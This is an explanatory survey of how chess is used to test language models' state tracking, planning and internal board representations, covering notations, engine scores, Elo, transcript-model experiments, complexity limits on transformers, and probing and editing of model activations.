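# Chess Knowledge and Planning in Language Models

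## What chess can test in a language model

A language model is a computer system that predicts text. Researchers use chess to study whether a model that produces correct statements about a subject also represents the underlying facts internally, and whether those facts guide what it does. These questions are hard to settle with conversations or essays, which seldom have an answer key. Chess has complete and exact rules, so a short program can compute the true position after any sequence of moves, and a strong chess program can grade any move.

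Shannon and Turing wrote about chess-playing computers in the 1950s, and for decades researchers used the strength of chess programs to measure progress in machine intelligence. This became less common after IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, according to *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), which presents 3,500 chess questions for language models. The practice returned with language models, which were not built for chess.

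### How a language model produces a move

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In the textbook's example, the next word after "so long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. To generate text, a program draws one word according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. In practice, the model uses tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a chess model, a token may be the name of a square.

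The model itself is a neural network with a large number of parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit the training text. After training they stay fixed. Activations are the numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, while it processes a particular input, and they differ from one input to the next. One run from input to output is a forward pass. Course notes from Calvin University describe its last step. By then the network has turned the text into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. It multiplies this vector with a stored vector for each word w in the vocabulary (a dot product), which gives a score z(w), and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

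P(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), where the sum runs over all words v in the vocabulary.

Within one forward pass, a language model computes in its activations, so that is where to look for any chess position it computes while choosing a move. A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called a chain of thought. Each token of that text requires another forward pass, and the model can read its earlier reasoning as it continues.

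### Writing down moves and positions

Chess players name each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row, so that White's king starts on e1. Three text formats build on these names. Here is the same short opening in each:

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| PGN | 1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 |
| UCI | e2e4 c7c5 g1f3 |
| FEN | rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2 |

The programmer Steven J. Edwards devised PGN (Portable Game Notation) in 1993. It records a whole game, with the players' names, the date and the result above the moves. In PGN, "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3. The notation shows where the knight came from only if two knights could make the move. The UCI format comes from the Universal Chess Interface, a protocol through which chess programs communicate. Meyer-Kahlen's specification, *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, defines a move by its starting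 square and destination, as in g1f3. White's kingside castling is e1g1, and e7e8q promotes a pawn to a queen.

FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation) describes a position rather than a game. The example comes from the *PGN Standard*, which defines six fields. The first field lists the rows from the eighth down to the first, with capital letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. For example, "5N2" means five empty squares, a white knight, and two more empty squares. The "b" means it is Black's move, and "KQkq" means both sides may still castle on either wing. The dash means no pawn has just advanced two squares and become open to en passant capture. The last two numbers count the half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the full moves in the game.

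The choice of format affects what a test measures. A FEN string gives the model the position, while a list of moves requires the model to work it out, a task known as state tracking. UCI notation doesn't name the piece being moved, so a reader needs the earlier moves to know which piece "g1f3" refers to. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) uses this property by splitting each UCI move into two tokens, such as "e2" and "e4". The model then needs two forward passes per move, and an examiner can stop it after the starting square.

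### Engines and centipawns

An engine is a chess program whose evaluations can serve as the answer key. Wen and colleagues use Stockfish. Its developers explain its search through minimax, a basic procedure that examines the available moves, the replies to each and so on, evaluates the resulting positions, and chooses the move with the best outcome against the best replies. Stockfish itself discards most branches early so that it can search the others more deeply.

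A chess engine reports a score and a principal variation, the sequence of moves it calculates to be best for both sides. In an example from the UCI specification, White is to move after 1. e4 e5, and the engine returns a score of 20 centipawns with the line f1c4 g8f6 b1c3. A centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn, so White is slightly better, by a fifth of a pawn.

That was the traditional meaning, at least. Stockfish's developers have since tied the scale to results: a score of 100 centipawns now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and zero means an almost certain draw. Other scales exist. A forum post on the chess site Lichess, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, quotes that site's own conversion:

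Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1).

At 100 centipawns this gives 59%. On Stockfish's scale, nearly all games that aren't wins are draws, so 100 centipawns correspond to an expected score of about 75%, counting a draw as half a point. Seminar notes from the University at Buffalo caution that centipawn values are specific to each program. The sign can also differ between sources, because a positive value may mean an advantage for White, for the engine, or for the player to move.

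Equal steps on the scale also don't have equal consequences. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), from the project behind the Leela Chess Zero engine, points out that a change from one pawn to two usually makes a game mostly lost, while a change from ten to eleven makes no difference. A move that loses 100 centipawns (one pawn) may therefore be a blunder or hardly matter, depending on the evaluation before it.

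Engine scores are also less certain than the rules. The rules determine whether a move is legal, but in most positions the choice of best move rests on a very strong engine's estimate. Stockfish's developers acknowledge that its heavy pruning causes it to miss some short checkmates until it has searched to a high depth. This uncertainty hardly matters when testing a language model that errs in simple positions, but it matters more when two good moves are close in strength.

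### The Elo formula

Strength over whole games has its own measure, the Elo rating. For two players whose ratings differ by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The rating formula gives equally rated players an expected score of 0.5 each, a player with a 200-point lead 0.76, and one with a 400-point lead 0.91. An expected score includes draws, so it differs from the chance of winning. A player can average 0.76 over a hundred games with 76 wins and 24 losses, or with 52 wins and 48 draws. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, prescribes a table in its rating regulations that gives 0.76 and 0.92 for the same two leads. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, an older handbook text, describes the formula as a close approximation to such tables. The formula and the table are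 both models of how players perform. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, refers to his own analysis of 53,305 tournaments, in which results did not follow FIDE's table.

Researchers rate a language model by using the formula to calculate a rating difference from its score. If p is the share of points the model scored, the difference is d = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)), so a model that scores 76% stands about 200 points above its opponents. The equation has no finite solution for a model that loses every game (FIDE enters a notional 800 points), so the opponents have to be of roughly suitable strength. Their ratings must also be known in order to turn the difference into a rating for the model. Stockfish's developers stress that ratings from groups with different reference points are not comparable, so a rating of 1500 from games against weakened engines need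 not equal 1500 on a website or in a FIDE tournament.

### Three kinds of system

Research on chess and neural networks deals with systems that have little in common except the game.

A transcript model is a language model trained only on sequences of chess moves, and it never receives a board. Toshniwal and colleagues built such models. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) also uses small transcript models, which take PGN as input and predict the next move without a separate search program. Transcript models learn to continue games as the players did, including their mistakes.

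A board-input network receives the position itself. Leela Chess Zero is the main example, and DeepMind's AlphaZero was an earlier one. These networks are not language models. They rate the possible moves and estimate the game's result, and in normal play a search program runs the network many times before each move.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants, are trained on broad text, and chess rule books, commentary and game records are a small part of it. Wen and colleagues think the training data almost certainly included the chess formats PGN, UCI and FEN.

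A finding about one kind of model does not apply to another without further argument. Finding the position of the pieces inside a board-input network is not evidence of state tracking, because the network received the position as input, whereas a transcript model has to construct it. A transcript model cannot state a rule in English, so researchers have no explanation to compare with its moves. Outsiders can read the text that many general-purpose models produce but cannot inspect their activations. Papers sometimes pool the evidence from different kinds of model. For example, *Mixture of Masters* places work on AlphaZero beside work on transcript models and draws one conclusion about "strong chess models". That conclusion may be right, but the two sets of studies test different things.

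Some systems combine a language model with a chess network. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, for example, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connect the two so that the language model can use the chess network's internal representations. The combined system's chess skill is not evidence of what a language model learns from text alone.

### Five claims about what a model knows

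Someone who says that a language model "knows chess" may mean any of five things, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim about a model's chess knowledge is that it states the rules correctly. Asking it questions is enough to establish this, but correct answers show little else, because beginners' books explain how a knight moves and the model may be repeating one of them.

A model tracks the position if it can work out from the moves alone where every piece stands. A general-purpose model can show this by writing the FEN after, say, fifteen moves. A transcript model has to be tested through the moves it predicts. Toshniwal and colleagues give the example e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, followed by the single token f1. White's bishop stands on f1 and can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the model predicts g1, it may not have identified the piece as a bishop. If it predicts g2,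 it may have lost track of the pawn on that square. A common move is often legal by luck, so the test needs many unfamiliar games. The predicted moves only have to be legal, because judging their quality would test strategy as well as knowledge of the rules and the position.

The usual evidence that a model encodes the chess position in its activations comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact, such as which piece is on a given square, from those activations. The probe might compute part of the answer itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that a probe's score depends on its design and data as well as on the model.

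An encoding could also have no effect on the model's moves, so showing that the model uses it requires further evidence. In philosophy, Harding's "Use Criterion", which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, requires that the system use the information to perform the task. Researchers can test this directly by changing the activations and checking whether the moves change as predicted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from the board game Othello, where editing the encoded board should lead the model to make moves that are legal on the edited board. Harding also requires that an encoding could be wrong, a condition that *Representation in large language models* rejects. Errors are useful evidence in chess whether or not that condition is right. For example, an illegal move that would have been legal if a captured bishop were still on c4 suggests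 that the model chose the move using an outdated board.

A model looks ahead if it uses information about future moves to choose the present one. To search, it must also compare several lines by an explicit procedure. Strong moves do not establish either, since a model can find a sacrifice by recognizing a familiar pattern, without any calculation. Evidence of looking ahead would have to show that the network represents later moves and that disturbing this representation changes the move it plays. The Calvin University notes state that a language model "never looks ahead", meaning that its input does not include later tokens. The network may still compute what is likely to follow.

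### Applied knowledge

Applied knowledge shows in a system's choices, not only in its answers about the subject. Suppose a model correctly explains that a pinned piece may not move if this exposes its own king. Then, in a position with White's king on e1, a white knight on c3, a black bishop on b4 and d2 empty, the model moves the knight, which breaks the rule it stated. Chess engines are the opposite case. Bhaskar and colleagues call them "silent experts" because they play superbly but explain nothing.

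A move is evidence that a model applied its knowledge only if that knowledge affects which move it should choose. A rook move in the position above is legal whether or not the model considered the pin, so a good test uses positions in which the tempting move is wrong. A model given only the move list may move the pinned knight because it has lost track of the bishop, which is a failure of state tracking. To separate this from a failure to apply the rule about pins, the examiner can supply the position or first ask the model where the pieces are.

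### Why chess, and the main reservation

Chess suits these questions because the moves completely determine the position. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) therefore treats the game as an exactly checkable test of state tracking. Researchers can also ask about moves that nobody played, since the rules determine what position would have followed.

A language model cannot memorize every possible chess game. White has 20 possible first moves and usually more choices later. If every turn offers 30 legal moves, there are 30^10, or about 590 trillion, ways to play the next ten half-moves from a single position. A model may still reproduce common openings from its training data, because players often repeat the same first moves.

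Researchers can also adjust the difficulty of chess questions. Wen and colleagues start with questions about the rules, then move to tactical patterns, short calculations and the judgement of whole positions. They take puzzles from Lichess, which rates each one based on human solvers' successes and failures. They can also make a question about an engine's score harder by moving the possible answers closer together.

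The main reservation is that skill at chess may be a poor guide to ability at other tasks. Deep Blue beat the world champion but could only play chess. Chess has a fixed goal and hides no information from the players, whereas most practical work involves missing facts and disputed aims. Extra chess games in the training data could raise a model's playing strength without improving its other abilities. Weak play is just as hard to interpret, because a model may plan competently in a field that its training data covers better. Wen and colleagues call chess "a useful barometer" for the depth and quality of machine thinking, but chess results alone cannot establish this. Tests outside chess are needed to find out whether playing strength rises and falls with ability elsewhere.

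## Keeping track of the position from the moves

A chess program keeps a board in memory and updates it after every move. It empties the starting square, puts the piece on its destination, and adjusts the few facts that the board doesn't show, such as whether a side may still castle. A language model trained on game transcripts has no such built-in board, so any record of the position in its activations must be learned during training.

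Researchers can try to read that record from the model's activations, or they can test state tracking through behavior alone by checking the moves or positions the model produces against the rules.

### A free bishop and a pinned knight

After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6, the prompt f1, the bishop's square, again has five correct completions: e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. All five are legal only because White's opening move took the pawn off e2. Had White begun with d2d4 instead, the pawns on e2 and g2 would block the bishop, and no completion would be legal. A model could still answer b5 or c4 simply because those squares often follow f1 in the training data.

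A pin is harder to handle correctly from move frequencies alone. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 d7d6 f1b5 b8c6 d2d4, it is Black's move, and the knight on c6 stands between White's bishop on b5 and Black's king on e8. The knight could normally move to a5, b4, b8 or e7, or take the pawn on d4, but all of these moves are illegal here because they would expose the king to the bishop. To rule them out, a model has to combine the positions of the bishop, the knight and the king with the fact that d7 has been empty since Black's second move. In the very common opening e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5, the bishop and the knight are on the same squares, but the knight can move freely because a pawn on d7 shields the king.

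The prompt "c6" has no correct completion because the knight on c6 is pinned. An examiner can instead ask for a knight move without saying which knight. The only correct starting square is then g8, where Black's other knight stands.

### Tracking learned from move lists

Toshniwal and colleagues used both kinds of prompt in their test. They took Millionbase, a collection of nearly 2.9 million games, removed duplicates and very short or very long games, and trained models on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 of the rest. Each model was a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, in which every layer can use all earlier tokens. The models had 12 layers and about 85 million parameters, and they learned only to predict the next token.

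The test used 1,000 positions from other games, each reached after 51 to 100 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn). None of the move sequences leading to these positions had occurred in training. The test left out pawn moves as too simple. An end-square prompt named the square a piece stood on, and the model's most probable next token counted as correct if it was a square the piece could legally move to.

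A start-square prompt needs a token for the type of piece, such as N for knight, but UCI notation has no such tokens. The researchers therefore inserted piece letters before a random 15% or 25% of moves during training, depending on the size of the training set. At test time, a piece letter appeared only in the prompt, not in the game record, and the model had to name a square from which a piece of that type could move.

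| Training games | Start square correct, letters in training | End square legal, no letters | End square legal, letters in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 91.3% | 74.0% | 88.4% |
| 50,000 | 98.2% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| 200,000 | 100.0% | 97.7% | 97.0% |

These figures are for the piece that the player moved next. When the prompt named another piece that had a legal move, end-square accuracy for the model trained on 200,000 games without letters fell from 97.7% to 91.9%. Part of the drop comes from the training data, since players make sensible moves and the other piece often has none. A model that fully applied the rules would score equally well on both pieces, so the higher figure partly reflects how common sensible moves are in the training data.

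A stricter score supports the same conclusion. For a piece with five legal destinations, it measures how many of the model's five most probable tokens are legal. The best model without letters scored 85.6%. It matched the player's actual destination only 52% of the time, compared with about 20% for a random choice among the legal squares, but this mainly tests chess judgement.

The errors show that the hard part of the task is locating several pieces at once. Without piece letters, the model trained on 15,000 games made 168 errors in 1,000 prompts by moving a piece in a way its type never moves, such as a bishop along a row. These errors fell to 16 with 50,000 games and to one with 200,000. Moves through an occupied square fell more slowly, from 48 to 30 to 10, as did moves that left the player's own king in check, from 40 to 25 to 12. To identify the piece on one square, the model mostly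 has to find the last move that arrived there, but to detect a blocked path or an exposed king, it has to locate several pieces from the moves.

Training with piece letters helped the model identify piece types, which UCI notation leaves out. With the smallest training set, the letters cut piece-type errors from 168 to 20, while moves through occupied squares rose slightly, from 48 to 58. With the largest set, the model had already learned to identify the pieces, and the letters made almost no difference to the legality of its moves.

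The test covers pins less fully than its error categories suggest. Its end-square prompts only name pieces that have at least one legal move, and a knight pinned to its king has none, so it never appears in them. On the prompts for the piece actually moved, the best model failed to protect the king 12 times, and 8 of those errors came from the 53 positions in which the king was already in check.

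Toshniwal and colleagues also limited how far back the model could look. With 50,000 training games, a transformer that could attend only to the latest 50 tokens, or 25 half-moves, gave a legal end square 86.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% when it could attend to the whole game. An LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory, did so 73.8% of the time. The current position contains almost everything needed to decide which moves are legal, so a network that stored the board and updated it after each move would rarely need the early moves. The transformer may instead be recomputing the position from all the moves at each step.

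### A limit on networks of fixed depth

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that tracking a chess position from moves written as start and end squares belongs to a class of problems that transformers probably cannot solve for games of every length.

The argument uses circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many steps must happen one after another. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. Its circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1. In the class NC¹, the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Earlier work by Merrill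 and Sabharwal placed transformers within TC⁰. A transformer processes all tokens in parallel, and its number of layers stays the same when the game gets longer.

Some tracking is easy under this restriction. A shallow circuit can tell whether a light is on after a thousand presses of a switch, because it only has to count the presses and check whether the total is odd. Now suppose a text lists swaps among five balls in a row, such as first and third, then third and fifth. Finding where a given ball ends up, for any list of swaps, is complete for NC¹, which means that every problem in NC¹ reduces to it. If a fixed-depth circuit could solve it, the class of problems such circuits can solve would equal NC¹.

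Merrill and colleagues rebuilt the five balls on a chessboard. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. To exchange the rook with the queen on c8, Black plays six moves:

1. a8a7: the rook steps down.
2. c8c6: the queen comes down two squares.
3. a7c7: the rook crosses behind the queen.
4. c6a6: the queen crosses the other way.
5. c7c8: the rook goes up to the queen's old square.
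6. a6a8: the queen goes up to the rook's old square.

Between these moves, White moves a piece back and forth from a1 to b1. Similar sequences exchange any other two of the five pieces, so any list of swaps can be written as a list of chess moves. Rooks and queens can both move in straight lines, so the text "a8a7" is the same for either piece. Whether the rook ends up back on a8 therefore depends on the entire chain of swaps, and a system that always tracks the board correctly also solves the five-ball problem.

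The conclusion assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the network's depth stays fixed as the game grows without limit, and that the precision of its numbers grows at most logarithmically with the game's length. This is a worst-case result, so one family of sequences that the network gets wrong is enough to establish it. The construction also ignores the draw rules, under which repeated positions would end the game well before the sequences became very long.

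The result also depends on the notation. PGN would write Ra7 or Qa7, which identifies the piece that moved, and Merrill and colleagues note that standard notation may make tracking easier. Short restatements of the result tend to omit this condition. *M²RNN* (2026), for example, lists tracking chess moves among the tasks that transformers cannot do, without mentioning the notation.

The limit applies to a model that has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) states the TC⁰ bound specifically for transformers without a chain of thought. A model that writes down the position after each move only has to make one update at a time, and it can take more steps as it writes more text.

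None of this conflicts with the finding that 97.7% of predicted end squares were legal. Toshniwal and colleagues measured average accuracy on human games of at most 100 half-moves, in which players hardly ever move five major pieces back and forth around one another. A fixed network may also be deep enough for every game of practical length, because the required depth increases only slowly with length. A network that combines neighboring swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, needs 7 rounds for 128 swaps and 10 rounds for 1,024.

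Merrill and colleagues observed the increase experimentally, using a variant of the five-ball problem that allows only even permutations, those made of an even number of swaps. The number of layers a transformer needed to exceed 90% accuracy rose with the length of the sequence. A recurrent network, which updates a memory after each token, handled every tested length with one layer. S4 and Mamba, two recurrent designs with simpler updates, needed more layers for longer sequences, as the transformer did.

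### Ten million games and the full position

*Chess-World-Model*, by Benjamin Walker and Terry Lyons, extends this comparison to real chess. They trained networks on about 10 million Lichess games to output the complete position after every half-move. The output has 75 parts: the contents of the 64 squares, the side to move, castling rights, en passant, and FEN's two move counters. A position counts as correct only if all 75 parts are right.

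These networks are given the correct position at every step of training, so they are not transcript models in the sense used here. Their results show what an architecture can learn about tracking the position with this supervision, but not that it would learn the same thing from predicting moves.

Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent networks, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet, whose updates are richer than those of the original Mamba. At about 8 million parameters, the transformer gave the exact position 74.4% of the time on new human games, while the recurrent networks did so 96.6% to 99.1% of the time. At roughly 18 million parameters, all four exceeded 99.8%. About 17% of the move sequences in the human test also occurred in the training data, but the largest transformer still scored 99.95% on the rest, so memorized games do not explain this accuracy.

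Human games are a narrow sample of legal chess, so Walker and Lyons also tested the networks on games in which a program chose each move at random from the legal ones. This is a milder test than games selected by an adversary to cause errors. When the random games were cut to the lengths of human ones, the 18-million-parameter transformer dropped from 99.9% to 92.5%, and the largest one, with 37 million parameters, dropped from almost 100% to 97.4%. Mamba-3, the best recurrent network of the largest size, scored 99.0%. Every move in the random games had occurred somewhere in training, so unfamiliar vocabulary did not cause the drop. The networks had partly learned which positions people tend to reach, and on human games this is hard to distinguish from learning how moves change the board.

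Left at their full length, the random games averaged 328 half-moves, against 69 for the human ones. The share of exactly correct positions then depended heavily on how far the game had gone:

| Half-moves played | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 80–100 | 89.8% | 86.5% | 96.0% | 95.1% |
| 160–180 | 80.0% | 80.2% | 89.0% | 86.8% |
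| 240–260 | 72.8% | 82.0% | 88.3% | 13.2% |
| 320–340 | 37.6% | 34.5% | 46.4% | 1.3% |
| 400–420 | 0.0% | 14.3% | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| 500–520 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The scores of zero make the transformer's positions look worse than they were. Between 500 and 520 half-moves, it still got 93.5% of the individual parts right, so a typical wrong position had about five errors in 75. Some of these errors were in the counters. Across all the random positions, Gated DeltaNet reproduced the full board 87% of the time but both counters only 66% of the time, which helps explain the sudden collapse in its accuracy.

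The table only partly supports the theory. Recurrent designs did better at small sizes, as the proof predicts, but all four networks failed on very long games, including those whose updates should be powerful enough. Human games rarely last 400 half-moves, so the networks had few games of that length to learn from. An architecture that can represent a rule for games of any length may still fail to learn it from short games.

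### How small error rates add up

Accuracy per move can also give a misleading impression of whole games. If a model's moves are each legal with probability p, independently of one another, the chance of at least one illegal move among n is

1 − pⁿ.

For p = 0.99 and n = 40 this is 1 − 0.669, so a model that is right on 99% of moves has about a 33% chance of making at least one error in a 40-move game. At 97% accuracy per move the chance rises to 70%, and at 99.9% it falls to 4%. To have a 95% chance of completing 40 moves without an error, a model needs a per-move accuracy of about 99.87%. These errors matter in actual play, where general-purpose models sometimes lose games through illegal moves.

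The 97.7% figure from Toshniwal and colleagues should not be used in this formula, because their prompt names a piece that has a legal move, while a model playing a game also has to choose the piece.

Errors are also not independent in practice. On the random games cut to human length, the largest transformer in *Chess-World-Model* got 97.4% of positions exactly right. These games averaged 70 positions, counting the starting one, so if errors were independent, only about 16% of average-length games would be free of mistakes. The transformer got 77% of the games entirely right. Its errors clustered in a minority of games, as one would expect when a misplaced piece stays misplaced for many moves. The formula is therefore a rough guide, and for systems like this one it overstates how many games contain mistakes. It also doesn't measure how many mistakes those games contain, and a game with one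 mistaken position probably has many.

### Asking a general-purpose model for the board

A general-purpose model can be asked to write out the final position. *ChessGPT* (2023) includes an early version of this test, in which models convert a list of moves in UCI or PGN into FEN. It scores the answer by edit distance, the number of single characters to insert, delete or replace to get the correct string, converted into a similarity between 0 and 1. Two baseline models scored below 10%, which is too low to reflect poor tracking alone. Even copying out the FEN of the starting position would score higher for most later positions, so the baselines probably often failed to produce a FEN string at all.

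Aidan Cooper's PGN2FEN benchmark (2025) instead requires the exact final position. An exact match is clearly a success, but every other answer counts as the same failure, whether one castling right is wrong or the board is scrambled. Edit distance can score a serious error as a minor one. If a model omits one king and gets everything else right, 63 of the 64 squares are correct, but no legal game can continue from that position.

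*Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) scores positions by the moves they allow. A program starts from the position the model wrote, plays four random legal half-moves, and checks whether the same sequence is legal from the true position. The score is the share of sequences that pass. The program can also run the check in reverse, from the true position to the model's, which penalizes a board that lacks moves available in the true position.

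OpenAI's GPT-4o was given the PGN of 10,000 Lichess games, cut off at lengths between 5 and 50 moves. Its average score fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to about 0.015 for the longest. The short-game score was far above chance, since random boards scored about 0.0008 after five moves. The test requires four legal half-moves in a row, so if each had the same chance of being legal, that chance would be 88% for a score of 0.6 and 35% for a score of 0.015. Even by this more lenient measure, GPT-4o's boards for the long games were badly wrong, although PGN names the pieces and should make the task easier than UCI.

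GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores don't show what later models can do. The result also depends on the instructions. Harang and colleagues acknowledge that different wording, or a request to reason step by step, could change the boards considerably. A model that updates a written board after each move has a much easier task than one that must produce the final FEN immediately. They also regard a correct board after a long, unfamiliar game as strong evidence that the model tracked the game, whereas a wrong board may only mean that the model mishandled the format.

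## Finding and changing the board inside a model

Legal moves and correct FEN strings are only indirect evidence that a model encodes the position, since a model could also produce them from many partial rules. To decide between these explanations, researchers examine the activations of transcript models and then change them. Their argument that such a model represents the position and uses it has three premises:

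1. A simple probe can read the board from the model's activations.
2. The same kind of probe cannot read the board from an untrained network or from the input alone.
3. Changing the encoded board changes the model's moves as the new board predicts.

A probe only bears on whether a model's activations carry information about the board, which is not enough to show that the model represents it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information. They adopt Harding's conditions for representation, which also require that the model use the information and that the encoding could be wrong.

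### The linear probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many games, records its activations at one layer, and pairs them with the true positions, which a chess program computes. The model's own parameters stay fixed. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, gives the formula for square i and layer l:

P(i, l) = softmax(A(l) · W(i, l))

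A(l) is the list of 512 activations that the model computes at layer l, and W(i, l) is a 512 × 13 table of weights. Their product is a list of 13 scores, one for an empty square and one for each of the twelve kinds of piece (six white, six black). Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A full board needs 64 such tables, or 425,984 weights per layer.

Each score is a weighted sum of activations, so the 512 weights for "knight on f3" define a direction in activation space. The score rises as the activations move in that direction. Researchers later use the same direction to edit the model's internal board.

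Raw accuracy can make a useless probe look good. A chess game starts with 32 of the 64 squares empty, and captures only increase that number, so a probe that always predicts "empty" is right on at least 50% of squares. When 12 pieces remain, it is right on 52 of the 64 squares, or 81%.

One remedy is to score each kind of piece separately. Precision is the share of the knights reported by the probe that are really there, and recall is the share of the real knights that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

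F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A probe that always predicts "empty" has an F1 score of 0 for every piece. Converting accuracy into errors per board also helps. An accuracy of 75% means an average of 16 wrong squares per position, 95% means about three, and 99.6% means one wrong square in every four positions.

The main objection to the first premise is that the probe may compute the board instead of finding it. A powerful enough classifier could work out the position from activations that only store the list of moves. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes, because a weighted sum can't carry out a multi-step calculation. Earlier experiments with the board game Othello show how much the choice of probe can affect the results.

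### Othello and the choice of labels

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc may change color many times during a game, but the move list doesn't record these changes.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorization, they trained another model without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. That model's error rate on games from the complete set was 0.02%.

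Li and colleagues' linear probes, which labeled each square black, white or empty, were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% to 29% for an untrained network. A two-layer probe was wrong on only 1.7% at the model's best layer, while its error rate on an untrained network stayed above 25%. They concluded that the model encoded the board, but not in a simple linear form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a linear representation of the board in the same model by changing the probe's labels. The linear probe classified each square as empty, "mine" (holding a disc of the player to move) or "yours", and reached 99.6% accuracy. A linear probe that classified discs as black or white reached at most 75.0%.

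The difference arises because a disc's color depends on the combination of its owner and the turn. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. No weighted sum of owner and turn gives the right color in all four cases, but a two-layer probe can combine them. The two-layer probe had therefore probably computed a small part of the answer itself, consistent with the objection to the first premise. The experiment also shows that a probe can miss information that is present if the researcher's labels don't match the model's encoding.

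Both groups also edited the model's internal board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified a chosen disc as flipped, whereas Nanda and colleagues simply added the direction for the new label. Across 1,000 test positions, they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 2.72 errors on average without an edit, 0.12 with the stepwise method and 0.10 with addition. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, so the predictions can't have come from memorized games.

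### A chess model trained on human games

These results came from games of random moves. According to Karvonen, the same techniques had worked poorly on an Othello model trained on human games, perhaps because there were only 132,921 of them. Karvonen therefore turned to chess, where data is plentiful, and used 16 million games from Lichess.

Karvonen trained two transcript models, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 50 million, to predict PGN one character at a time. The smaller model's moves were legal 99.6% of the time and the larger one's 99.8%. Against the weakest level of Stockfish 16, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo, the smaller model scored 46% and the larger one 64%. By the Elo formula, those scores place the smaller model about 30 points below this opponent and the larger one about 100 points above it. The models can only take in 1,023 characters,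 so Karvonen stopped games after 90 turns and awarded a win to any side that Stockfish judged more than 100 centipawns ahead.

Karvonen checked 100 of the games the models played. By the tenth turn, none matched a game in the training data, so the models were not repeating games from it.

Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games outside the models' training data and tested them on 10,000 more. One set of 64 probes covered White's turns and another covered Black's, which avoided the Othello researchers' problem with labels. The table shows the accuracy at the best layer and the results for a second probe that classifies the players' skill.

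| Network | Squares correct | Skill group correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% | 70.2% |

Trained networks had F1 scores above 0.97 for every kind of piece, so empty squares alone can't explain their result. Untrained networks had F1 scores of 0.47 to 0.68 for pieces.

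Probes of untrained networks score well above zero because, as Li and colleagues point out, even random weights preserve some information about the moves. In chess, a probe can combine this information with where pieces usually stand, since many stay on their starting squares for much of the game.

### Is an untrained network a hard enough test?

The second premise depends on the baseline, and some baselines are too easy to beat. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on an untrained Othello network is only 34% to 37% accurate, while always answering "empty" was right on about 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data. Nanda and colleagues also report a harder baseline, which guesses the most common state of each square at that point in the game and is 61.8% accurate.

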